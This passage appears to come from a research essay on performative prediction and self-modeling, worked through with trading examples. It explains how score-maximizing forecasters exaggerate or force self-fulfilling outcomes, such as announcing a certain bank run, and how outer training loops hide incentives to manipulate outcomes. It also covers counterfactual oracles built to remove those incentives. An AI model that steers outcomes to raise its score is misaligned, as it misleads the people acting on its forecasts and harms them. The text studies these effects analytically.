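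D(m) denotes the data that appear when model m is in use. Model m is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(m). It is performatively optimal if no other model n would have a lower average loss on D(n), the data n would produce, than m has on D(m). In the example, with loss defined as negative profit, the stable choice is 6.67 units and the optimal choice is 5.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

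ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ how sharply the loss curves upward around the best model, and β how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the model or the data. In the trading example γ and β are both 1 and ε is L, so retraining settles when L is below 1. When L is exactly 1, the trader alternates between buying 10 units and buying none. When L is 1.2, it buys 10 units, sells 2 short, buys 12.4, sells 4.9 short, and keeps swinging more widely. A trader that moved only halfway to its new answer each time would settle at the same stable point for any L below 3.

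Some problems have no stable point. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, mentions a forecast of the fastest route to a destination, which becomes wrong when so many drivers follow it that the road jams. In a similar example from Perdomo and colleagues, an event happens whenever the forecast puts its probability below one half, and doesn't happen otherwise. Retraining then produces forecasts that alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

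The difference between the two points matters less when influence is small. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the distance between them is at most proportional to ε. In the first row of the table, ignoring impact costs the trader less than 1% of its profit.

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the analysis of retraining to neural networks by letting the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. In a review also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner trace the subject to work by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon in the 1950s, and discuss "performative power", a measure of how much a firm's predictions can change what people do. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that firms with a lot of this power can steer people toward outcomes more profitable for the firm. It also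 finds that researchers have tested many of the proposed methods only on theoretical models or synthetic data.

The stable trader's correct forecast is its most useful feature for studying self-modeling. It forecasts a gap of $6.67 and the actual gap is $6.67, so an auditor who checked its forecasts against prices would find no error. It lacks only a prediction of what the gap would be if it bought a different amount. Retraining has adapted the trader to its own influence without giving it any information about that influence.

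### Accurate forecasts and high-scoring ones

The trader that anticipates its influence buys less. A forecaster that anticipates its influence may instead exaggerate.

Each week, a hypothetical, widely read service publishes the probability that a share will rise. The probability is 70% if the service publishes nothing. Some readers buy because of the forecast, which adds two percentage points to the probability for every ten by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The accurate forecast is 75%, because publishing it makes the probability 75%. This is the biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers filled in.

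Squared error is a common way to score forecasts, with an event counted as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The honest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.1875. If the service publishes 83%, the true probability rises only to about 77%, so the forecast is wrong by almost seven points, but its expected error falls to 0.1833. The exaggeration makes the outcome more certain, which lowers the expected error by more than the misstatement raises it.

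Under a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, provided the forecast can't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that can affect the outcome. It calls a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is out. The paper proves that under mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. In 948 simulated problems with five possible outcomes each, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

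The most worrying example in King and Mertens's *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (2023) is a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Three forecasts (10%, 60% and 90%) are honest, because each becomes true if the newspaper publishes it. King and Mertens observe that it is hard to fault a true prediction, and a forecast of 90% would pass any later check of its accuracy. But a forecast of 10% would have been just as accurate and would probably have spared the bank.

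The formula behind the example implies an even worse result for an AI that maximizes its score. It scores best by forecasting a run with 100% certainty, which raises the true probability to 94.6%. The expected squared error is then 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10% or 90%. An AI that is simply retrained on the results drifts to an honest forecast, which is 10% if it starts below 60% and 90% if it starts above 60%.

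With two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like, but only by penalizing errors extremely unevenly. To hold the error to 0.01 when the outcome can move one-for-one with the forecast, their rule penalizes small mistakes near a probability of two thirds over 100,000 times as heavily as the same mistakes near one half. They prove that any rule with such a guarantee is uneven in this way. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

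Methods that treat the outcome as fixed while improving the forecast are more successful. Under suitable conditions, retraining leads to honest forecasts, and so does a prediction market in which every trader is small. Ignoring a forecast's effect on the outcome therefore helps keep forecasts honest, even though the same kind of ignorance costs the price taker money in the trading example.

### What a second training loop can reward

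So a program trained only for accuracy may or may not steer outcomes, depending on how its training uses the score. Here is what three kinds of training would do to the share forecast:

| Training | Published forecast | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| On records from before the service published anything | 70% | 74% |
| Repeatedly, on outcomes after publication, treated as fixed | 75% | 75% |
| By trying different forecasts and keeping those that score best | 83% | 77% |

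Reinforcement learning on the score falls in the last row, because the score already includes the forecast's effect on the share. But the reward for steering is tiny here. A developer comparing the honest forecast with the exaggerated one would need about 29,000 published forecasts of each before the difference in scores reached two standard errors. The incentive is much stronger in the bank-run example, where announcing that a run is certain reduces the expected error by 40%.

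Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that developers can also move a program into the last row by accident. They call an incentive hidden if a behavior would improve performance but the training method doesn't lead the program to learn it. In their first test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes easy to predict. With ordinary training, programs almost never exploited this.

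Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The measure of performance stayed the same, but now the programs often sacrificed accuracy on one number to make the other predictable. Large populations and short intervals made this more likely, because a large population is more likely to contain a program that does this by chance, and frequent copying spreads the behavior.

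The second test was a game that each program played against its own past choices. Cooperating lowered the reward by 0.5 immediately and raised it by 1 on the next step. The programs learned only from immediate rewards, so they should never have cooperated. They almost never did without the outer loop, but many learned to cooperate with it.

The programs cooperated even when the outer loop compared them after every step, so its judging them over a longer period can't be the only explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a program that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is now benefiting from that earlier choice. The outer loop then credits the current choice with that benefit. They found the same error in a Q-learning program with no outer loop, which kept cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only after they gave it an artificial first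 memory and a favorable starting point.

Their remedy, context swapping, moves each program to a different copy of the environment after every step, so any investment it makes in the future benefits another program. With swapping, the results of both tests were close to those of ordinary training, although with ten programs and a comparison at every step, up to 20% of choices were still cooperative.

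Context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation, where programs recommended news articles and the recommendations changed readers' interests. The outer loop made the recommendations more accurate, but it also changed the readers more. Among equally accurate programs, those with the outer loop changed readers more only when accuracy was above 60%, so weaker programs apparently couldn't exploit their influence on readers. Krueger and colleagues think swapping failed because the interests of the simulated groups of readers diverge, and a good recommendation for one group can be a bad one for another. A firm that rotated its forecasting programs among different stocks might have the same problem.

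These environments are very simple, and population-based training is an unusually powerful outer loop because it copies everything a program has learned. But a fund that runs twenty forecasting programs and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best does much the same thing. If its trades follow the forecasts and move prices, the fund could end up selecting programs whose forecasts come true because it acts on them.

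### Does steering require self-awareness?

Abram Demski explored the question for a much more capable system in a 2019 short story about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine that learns to predict whatever its owners ask about. The characters argue about whether its forecasts will be self-fulfilling, coming true because people believe them. An engineer sees no real distinction between the machine's answer and the event it predicts. A mathematician points out that the learning process is not guaranteed to produce self-fulfilling forecasts and could just as easily cycle, as the price taker does when L is 1.

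John Maxwell replied that such a machine might model itself as just another object in the world. Its model wouldn't include the prediction it was about to make, so it couldn't choose a forecast for its effects. The main objection is that training keeps whatever reduces error. If the machine's live forecasts affect the events used to score it, training will favor a version that happens to account for its own influence. This pressure is absent if the machine trains only on old data that it couldn't have affected. The table above suggests that both sides are right, but about different kinds of training.

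Maxwell later argued in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* that self-fulfilling forecasts can arise without any self-knowledge. Suppose people keep asking the machine the same question, and each answer accounts for their likely reaction to the previous one. If the first forecast of the share were 50%, the next would be 70%, then 74%, then 74.8%, and finally 75%. The machine needs access to the last published forecast, but it doesn't need to recognize that forecast as its own. Two machines that used each other's forecasts could reach 75% in the same way.

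This process produces honest forecasts rather than exaggerated ones, so it is closer to adapting than to steering. It can still do damage in a case like the bank run, where one honest forecast leads to a much worse outcome for everyone than another.

Maxwell suggests asking what will happen if everyone ignores the forecast. AI systems may be worse at conditional questions like this than at ordinary ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

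### Rewarding forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, build a similar idea into training. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Their counterfactual oracle receives a reward only in occasional episodes when nobody sees its answer and an automatic system later scores the forecast against the outcome. It therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its forecast.

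One experiment tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6, the network learned to forecast 6, and publication raised the actual profit to 7.8. The network's error therefore disappeared when its forecasts went unread, but not when they were published. Retraining it on the published cases would eventually have led it to forecast 10.5, which would come true but raise the profit 75% above the original 6.

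The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to manipulate anyone, but it loses some accuracy as a result. It also learns only from the unread episodes and can answer only questions a machine can check. If people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, the first may base its forecast on the second one's influence. This would be a serious problem in financial markets, where many firms forecast the same prices. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which the answers go unread only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. People can then read every answer, but the quality of the answers depends on how well that world is modeled.

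A fund's counterfactual forecast predicts what the price would do if the fund stayed out of the market. Leclère and colleagues try to reconstruct that price from records. A fund could train on such cases directly by randomly skipping some of its planned trades, much like the random variation Schmitt recommends. It would still need an impact model to decide how much to buy, because the counterfactual forecast leaves out the fund's own effect on the price.

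The second design in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a short list of safe answers. The oracle therefore can't easily manipulate people with a cleverly worded message, but its forecasts can still be self-fulfilling. If it names the stock that will rise most next week, readers may buy that stock and make the forecast come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it.

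*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making forecasters compete instead. If two equally good forecasters each receive only the difference between their own score and the other's, neither gains by making the outcome easier to predict, because that helps its rival just as much. The paper applies the idea to people who choose between actions using forecasts about each one.

### AI forecasts in live markets

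AI forecasters are now good enough for people to act on their predictions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in Metaculus's summer 2026 comparison, a statistically insignificant difference. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a startup founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. In September 2026, the investing app Public began letting customers' AI agents trade on real-world events or use prediction-market prices as a signal for other investments, according to Grigera Naón (2026) in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*.

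Market prices also influence the forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that had an average squared error of 0.075 when it could see the market price, compared with 0.096 for the price alone. AI forecasts lead to trades and prices influence AI forecasts, but there is much less evidence on how far the trades move prices. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes the research on AI's role in amplifying prediction-market signals as limited and its own strongest claims on the subject as speculative. The founder's profits don't show how far the trades moved prices, since a trader can profit from a good forecast without affecting the price much.

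A large bet can move a market's price without affecting the event itself, as with a bet on tomorrow's weather. The risk of a self-fulfilling forecast is greater when the people who decide the outcome are watching the market. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studies language models on "mention markets", where people bet on whether a particular word will come up in a company's earnings call. An executive who had seen the price could choose to say the word. But the study used historical data and lists feedback effects among the things it didn't examine.

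Direct tests of whether language models learn to steer the outcomes they forecast are hard to find. Because the outcomes of past questions are already fixed, testing on them can't detect steering, and training on them doesn't reward it, even with reinforcement learning. Developers create an incentive to steer when they score a model on live questions that its published forecasts or trades can affect, and then use those scores to change the model or choose between versions.

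Accuracy alone may not show whether a forecast has changed the outcome. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) finds that forecasts of social events can always be made to hold up against the outcomes, even when they shape those outcomes, but that such forecasts are often undesirable. To detect this influence, developers would have to withhold some forecasts at random and see whether the events turned out differently.

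Even a positive result wouldn't show that the model had information about its own influence. In Krueger and colleagues' first test, the successful programs contained little more than their two current predictions. Selection had favored a prediction above 0.5, but the programs stored no information about why that prediction worked.

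## A small neural network that learned the effects of its own actions

Ye trained a small neural network to predict a signal that was partly caused by the network's own actions, then searched its internal state for information about those actions. The network did not trade in a market and was not rewarded for acting, so the experiment tests only whether a network that learns the effects of its actions also keeps a record of those actions in its internal state.

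Animals face a similar problem, because moving changes what they see and feel. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) explains that in many animals, the brain sends a copy of each movement command to its sensory systems, which use it to cancel the movement's predictable effects. Whatever remains is more likely to come from outside. A trading program could use its own orders in the same way, to separate its own impact on prices from the effects of news.

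### Disconnecting the action

Ye's signal has four channels, each consisting of two waves and a little noise. The network has 192 units and is recurrent, so its internal state carries over from one step to the next. At each step it predicts all four channels and calculates an action, a single number, from its state. The simulation doubles this number and adds the result to the first channel. The action doesn't affect the other three channels.

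Nobody told the network which channel it was affecting. But when Ye disconnected the action, the prediction error on the first channel rose by a factor of 13.8, while the errors on the other three stayed the same. The network was still including its effect on the first channel in its predictions after that effect was gone. A trading program with an impact model would make the same kind of error if its orders stopped reaching the exchange and it did not detect the failure.

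Any predictor might do badly after a sudden change in its signal, so Ye also tested a control whose action was random noise with the same average, variance and persistence over time. This noise still moved the first channel but didn't depend on the network's state. After 2,000 steps without the action, the original network had recovered to 74.8% of its normal accuracy and the control to 57.2%.

This kind of learning required training only the layer that turns the network's state into a prediction. The recurrent part kept its random starting weights. The prediction layer reads the same state that determines the action, so in effect it only has to learn how far the action moves the first channel. The control's prediction layer can't compute the action from the state it reads, which may be enough to explain why the two networks recovered differently.

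### Agency gain

To measure how much it helps to know the action, Ye trained two predictors that read the same internal state. Only one of them also receives the action. Agency gain is the difference between their errors:

agency gain = squared error without the action − squared error with the action

Suppose a share price typically moves 20 cents between a fund's orders, for reasons unrelated to them, and each order moves it another 10 cents up or down. A predictor that receives the orders as input has an average squared error of 20², or 400. One that doesn't has an error of 20² + 10², or 500. The agency gain is the difference, 100, which is 20% of the second predictor's error.

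In Ye's main run, knowing the action reduced the error by 81%, and the average reduction over five runs was 84%. The reductions were this large because the actions were large compared with the signal. If an order moves the price by 0.1% and the price typically moves by 2% in a day, the reduction would be only about 0.25%, so a trading program's own influence would be much harder for it to learn.

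If the action never changes, agency gain falls to zero, because the predictor that isn't given the action still learns the action's effect as a normal feature of the signal. A program that sold the same number of shares every minute would have no agency gain, however far it pushed the price down.

A positive agency gain also doesn't show that the network treats the action as its own. When Ye used random actions that the network hadn't chosen, knowing the action removed 98.8% of the error, more than in the main run. *Agency emerges from asymmetric access to motor information in a minimal predictive framework* proposes almost the same measure, and its appendix, *Mathematical closure of agency definability*, argues that unequal information between the two predictors is enough to make it positive. A predictor given another trader's orders could therefore have a positive value too. The appendix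 shows that the value turns negative if the informed predictor is too far wrong about the delay between action and effect. A trading program that expected its impact at the wrong time could predict worse than one that ignored its own trades.

### A record of past actions

In the next experiment, the network alternated between bursts of action and quiet periods. Ye trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a fact from a network's internal state, to detect the 50 steps after each burst. Although Ye also trained the network to make this information available, the probe recognized only 12.3% of these steps. Making the action 50% stronger added just 1.9 percentage points, and a more complex probe did worse. Ye uses the term "encoding gap" for this difference between using an action in prediction and representing it in a readable form.

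Ye then gave the network one more input, a running trace of its past actions:

trace(t) = 0.95 × trace(t − 1) + 0.05 × |action(t)|

The trace loses half of its value in about 14 steps and 92% of it by the end of the 50-step window. With this input, the probe recognized 56.5% of the steps. (Neither percentage counts false alarms. A probe that always answered "recently acted" would score 100%.)

Ye concludes that a network needs a dedicated input for this kind of information. Ye argues that lack of training can't explain the gap, because the same training worked once the network had the trace. But the trace records the network's actions, so the network no longer has to remember them. Recurrent networks usually learn what to remember by passing errors back through earlier steps, which Ye's method was designed to avoid. The training may therefore have been unable to teach the network to remember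 its actions, even though it could teach the network to copy an existing record.

Remembering past actions was also of little use to the network. Each action took effect immediately and had no lasting effect, so an action from 20 steps ago did not help predict the next value. In a separate comparison, information about the current action reduced the error by 80.7% with the trace and by 81.1% without it.

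### What remained after training stopped

Ye also tested whether a network would keep information about itself after training for this ended. This experiment used an earlier version of the network, without the trace. Ye trained both the original and the control to represent whether they were currently acting. A classifier could then read this correctly 95.3% of the time from the original and 91.9% from the control. Ye then froze all the weights and ran both networks for another 5,000 steps. Accuracy was still 94.9% for the original, but it fell to 53.9% for the control, close to chance.

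If the information were only a leftover from training, both networks should have lost it to a similar degree. Ye's explanation is that the original network kept it because it helped with prediction, whereas it was not useful to the control. That explanation would support part of the strong claim about self-modeling, since information about oneself would last wherever it is useful.

However, the noise in the control also moved the first channel, so knowing when the noise was active should have helped the control too. Unlike the control, the original network calculated its action from its state, so its state contained information about the action whether or not prediction needed it. Because the weights were frozen, neither network could learn or unlearn anything during the 5,000 steps. The result shows that the information was more stable when the network produced the action itself, but usefulness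 may not be the reason.

The test was also limited to current actions. In another experiment, Ye removed the extra training for "recently acted", and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%.

Ye worked alone, using a network with fewer than 100,000 parameters and only artificial signals. Most of the results come from a single run. In an earlier version of the paper, the code for two methods of training the network's actions contained errors. That version reported that, under one of these methods, the predictor that knew the action had a prediction error about 20 times as large as that of the predictor that didn't. After the correction, the two prediction errors were almost the same, though the method still failed because the network settled on a constant action. The revised paper also calls its conditions for separating self from world sufficient, where the earlier version called them necessary.

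Five versions of an attempt to extend the work to deliberate movement on a two-dimensional grid failed. Ye's network also couldn't detect when a second agent had acted on the same channel, with a success rate below 3%. A fund in an anonymous market has a similar problem when its competitors sell the same stocks.

### Other networks that keep track of their actions

Han (2026), in *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, started from Ye's code and reproduced a positive agency gain in 40 runs where the agent had to learn to avoid a tempting action that harmed it later. Han then compared two versions with nearly the same agency gain. Both avoided the action while they had a memory of specific past events. After Han erased that memory, only the version that had also used the events to change its long-term settings kept avoiding the action. This result is partly built into the design, since the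 other version had nowhere else to store the lesson. Han didn't repeat the test for the encoding gap.

Ye predicts that the gap will appear wherever a system compensates for its actions without a dedicated input that records them. The clearest evidence against this comes from a recurrent network that learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied this network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Simple probes of its internal state predicted where it would move next and which way it would push each box far better than probes given only the board. When Bush and colleagues altered the internal representations of these moves, the network's behavior changed accordingly.

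These were future actions, and they mattered for solving the puzzle. So a network can develop a readable record of its pending actions without a special input, at least when the task rewards planning and the training is long enough (250 million moves here).

The evidence on past actions is mixed. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied robot programs that imitate human demonstrations. The programs received the last 16 steps of observations, but their actions depended far less on their previous actions than the demonstrators' did. Training them to reconstruct their past actions as well as choose new ones made them much more successful. This fits Ye's finding that networks don't automatically use their past actions, though the remedy here was an extra training task rather than an extra input.

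Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 such programs for *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* and found that long histories often work without special measures. The type of network that Torne and colleagues used performed badly with long histories, while another type did well. In one task, a robot had to scoop marshmallows into a bowl exactly twice and then press a button. The bowl already held an unknown number of marshmallows, so the robot could succeed only by remembering its own scoops. After training on 100 demonstrations, it usually succeeded. Its input was the last 92 steps of observations, with no separate count of scoops. Knight Capital's router, which lost count of its trades in 2012, had neither a history of observations nor a separate count.

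Researchers have also trained networks directly on self-prediction. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024), networks that also had to predict their own internal states became simpler. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) trains networks to predict what will happen when someone alters part of their internal structure. Both studies trained networks to predict themselves, so they don't show that a network would learn to do this when trained only for something else, such as profit.

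### What this means for a trading program

Of the two kinds of self-knowledge, Ye's network had learned the effects of its actions, but without the trace it had little record of the actions themselves. A trading program can get that record from its fills, the list of its completed trades. This would be more useful than Ye's trace, which ignores whether an action was positive or negative. A program given only the amount it had recently traded, and not whether it had bought or sold, couldn't determine which way its impact was still pushing the price.

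Unlike Ye's network, a trader whose impact fades slowly needs a record of its own earlier trades to predict well. Micheli and Monod (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Optimal Execution Strategies*, trained a program to sell shares in such a market without giving it a formula for impact. Apart from the time, its only inputs were information about itself, namely the number of unsold shares and all its earlier trades in the order. The researchers left out the price because, except for the program's own impact, the price in their model moves at random.

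de Witt and Pakkanen (2026), in *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation*, gave their program 13 inputs, including its latest trade, its unsold shares and the accumulated impact of its earlier trades. On 4,900 simulated orders, it paid 2.13 basis points relative to the starting price, compared with 5.23 for a standard schedule that follows the usual trading volume. The comparison doesn't show how much the information about its own trades contributed.

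It would be hard for a program to reconstruct this information from prices. De Witt and Pakkanen fitted their impact model to the whole market's buying and selling, and kept only the stocks for which the model explained more than 2% of the variation in one-minute returns. About a third of the stocks failed even that test, and a single trader's orders would normally explain less than the whole market's.

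A program with a complete record and accurate price forecasts can still misjudge its options. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) describes systems that predict the results of possible actions and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to a goal. Sometimes they predicted a better result for an action that actually led further from the goal. Similarly, an impact model could fit past trades well and still rank two possible orders wrongly.

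A trading agent benefits from a record of its past trades because their impact on the market lingers. But a firm already has this record in its order database, and connecting the database to the agent is much easier than training a network to remember its trades. An agent with that connection has little need to develop its own record, which weakens the strong claim that lingering impact will lead an agent to keep track of what it has done.

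## What theorems prove about agents and self-models

A theorem about what every sufficiently capable agent must contain would be much stronger evidence about self-models than an experiment like Ye's, which can show only what one network learned. The best-known attempt at such a theorem is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970).

### The good regulator theorem

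A regulator acts to keep an outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. In Conant and Ashby's setup, the outcome depends on what happens in the system and how the regulator responds. They call regulation successful if the outcome's entropy, a measure of how much it varies, is as low as possible.

Suppose a broker wants its holdings to change by the same amount every day. When customers sell it 5,000 shares, it sometimes resells 5,000 and sometimes 4,000. Its daily change in holdings therefore varies needlessly, and it could reduce the entropy of that change by favoring one response. Conant and Ashby prove that an optimal regulator never mixes responses to the same event that lead to different outcomes. If several responses lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop all but one. This leaves a rule that assigns a single response to each event, which Conant and Ashby call a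 model of the system.

This is a very weak kind of model. The rule "resell whatever customers sell" involves no prediction about customers or prices. If customers never traded, the best rule would be to do nothing, and that would count as a model too. The entropy test doesn't require a good outcome, so a broker that lost exactly a million shares every day would pass it perfectly. Conant and Ashby also admit that some optimal regulators are not models in their sense, though they consider these unnecessarily complex. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* quotes the researcher John Wentworth, who wrote that Conant and Ashby's paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" of any math paper he had seen.

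*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) repairs the theorem by changing what it means to have a model. Whenever a regulator can keep itself and its environment within a set of acceptable states, an outside observer can assign a belief to each of the regulator's internal states. Each belief is a list of the conditions the environment might be in. These beliefs stay consistent as the regulator acts and receives new information.

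The theorem applies to every good regulator, but the beliefs an observer can attribute to one may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which can be interpreted as permanently believing that all is well with the door. A detective's beliefs, in contrast, change with each clue. Both the goal and the beliefs depend partly on how the observer chooses to interpret the system.

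A simple execution program can be almost as trivial as the doorstop. Suppose it starts with 100,000 shares, sells 20,000 every hour from ten o'clock, and stores only the time. At noon, an observer can attribute to the program the belief that 60,000 shares remain and that the price could be anything. Under the theorem, the observer can even credit it with a model of the whole market, including its own impact. But the program would behave the same way if its sales didn't affect the price, so it doesn't use a model of its impact to predict or decide.

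### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a more informative result about agents that can achieve many different goals. In their environment, the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. They assume that:

- there are finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
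- the probabilities never change;
- the agent sees the whole state, has at least two possible actions, and doesn't choose at random.

A goal is a sequence of steps, each of which requires the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions now, on the next move, or eventually. It can also offer a choice between sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

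If n is greater than 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

An experimenter can recover these estimates by giving the agent goals that it can meet in either of two ways. Suppose selling 1,000 shares at $50 lowers the price with probability 30%, and waiting at $50 leads to a fall with probability 10%, but the experimenter doesn't know these figures. The agent meets one such goal if it first buys a share, then sells 1,000 shares at $50 on 100 occasions, and the price falls after at most k of those sales. It also meets the goal if it first waits, then makes the same sales, and the price falls after more than k of them.

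When k is 10, more than 10 falls are almost certain, so a competent agent starts by waiting. When k is 60, it starts by buying. The experimenter tries every k from 0 to 100 and records where the agent's first action changes from waiting to buying. A perfect agent switches at about 30, which reveals the 30% probability. The experimenter can then repeat the procedure for waiting.

Each occasion takes two steps and the opening move adds one, so 100 occasions give a depth of 201. With a failure rate of 10%, the theorem allows these errors, in percentage points:

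| Depth | Occasions | Largest error for selling | Largest error for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 10 | 15.3 | 10.0 |
| 201 | 100 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 2,001 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The experimenter can be sure that selling makes a fall more likely at depth 201, but not at depth 21, where the two errors together could exceed the 20-point difference between selling and waiting. An agent that handles goals of depth 201 must therefore have an impact model, even if only implicitly in its choices.

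Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

The result doesn't apply to agents whose goals all concern the next state. An agent trying to maximize the chance that a price falls on the next move needs to know only that selling makes a fall more likely than waiting does, not how likely a fall is in either case. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover meaningful estimates of these probabilities from the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one.

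The theorem doesn't cover an ordinary execution program either, because the program has only one goal, to sell its order at low cost, and can't respond to others. Even for a more general agent, the theorem doesn't prove that the agent uses the model to plan.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see the whole state, provided their failure rate is below one half. This seems closer to a real market, but the goals still refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, even a perfect agent might not need to know the hidden probabilities.

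### What the recovered model leaves out

The recovered model gives the probability of each price after each possible trade, so it includes the effects of the agent's actions. It doesn't include which trade the agent will choose. An agent trying to push the price down and another trying to hold it steady could have the same model and make different trades. The theorem doesn't require either agent to have any information about its own decision rule.

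The model also can't explain a particular price change. If a fund sells and the price falls, the model gives the general probability of a fall without the sale, but not whether the price would have fallen that time. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that even exact transition probabilities generally aren't enough to answer such questions. The fund in the first section faced such a question when it had to divide a $1.50 fall between news and its own selling.

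Whether an agent needs its own record of past trades depends on what it can see. Richens and colleagues assume the agent sees the whole state. If impact fades slowly, the state has to include how much impact remains, so an agent that sees the whole state also sees a summary of its earlier trades.

Nayebi's theorems cover agents that see only part of the state and perform well on average. If two histories call for clearly different bets about the future, an agent that does well on those bets must distinguish the histories in its memory. A fund that has just sold three million shares might see the same price and order book as a fund that has sold none, but only the first should expect the price to rebound as the impact of its sales fades. To bet well on the rebound, it has to remember something about its own sales. This supports one step of the strong claim, from knowing the effects of one's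 trades to keeping track of them.

Nayebi also shows that an agent tested under several regimes needs to track which one it is in. Live trading and a replay of recorded prices could be two such regimes. An agent that had to predict its own impact well in both would need to distinguish them as far as its observations allowed. But a firm that trains a program only on replays never gives it this task. And an agent that can detect whether prices react to its orders may not represent either market as a test.

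### When others respond to the rule

In these theorems, an action in a given state always has the same probable consequences, whatever rule the agent used to choose it. Kyle's insider doesn't fit this assumption, because market makers set their prices according to the rule they expect. Suppose a fund can sell patiently or in a rush, and dealers adjust their prices to the behavior they have learned to expect. The fund's average price per share is:

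| Dealers expect | Fund sells patiently | Fund rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | $49.90 | $49.95 |
| Rushing | $49.70 | $49.80 |

Rushing brings a better price whatever the dealers expect, so a program that learns the value of each action will rush. The dealers will come to expect this, and the fund will get $49.80, whereas a fund that always sold patiently would get $49.90.

Bell and colleagues studied such problems in 2021. According to the summary of their results in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), programs that learn the values of actions can settle only on a ratifiable policy, and may fail to find the best policy. A policy is ratifiable if it still looks best after others have adjusted to it. Patience is not ratifiable, because the fund could gain five cents by rushing when dealers expect patience.

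A program could choose to trade patiently if it had a model of how dealers respond to its rule. That model would require information about the rule itself, not only about the effects of each order. But the fund's developers could also run a patient program for a few months, then a hurried one, and keep whichever earned more. The patient program would earn more, and it would need no information about its own rule.

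### Three things to model

Knowing its own rule can also make prediction easier for an agent. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of model. An environment model predicts observations for any sequence of actions, an agent model predicts actions for any sequence of observations, and a joint model predicts which observations and actions will actually occur together. Information that is enough to predict prices may not be enough for an agent to predict its own orders.

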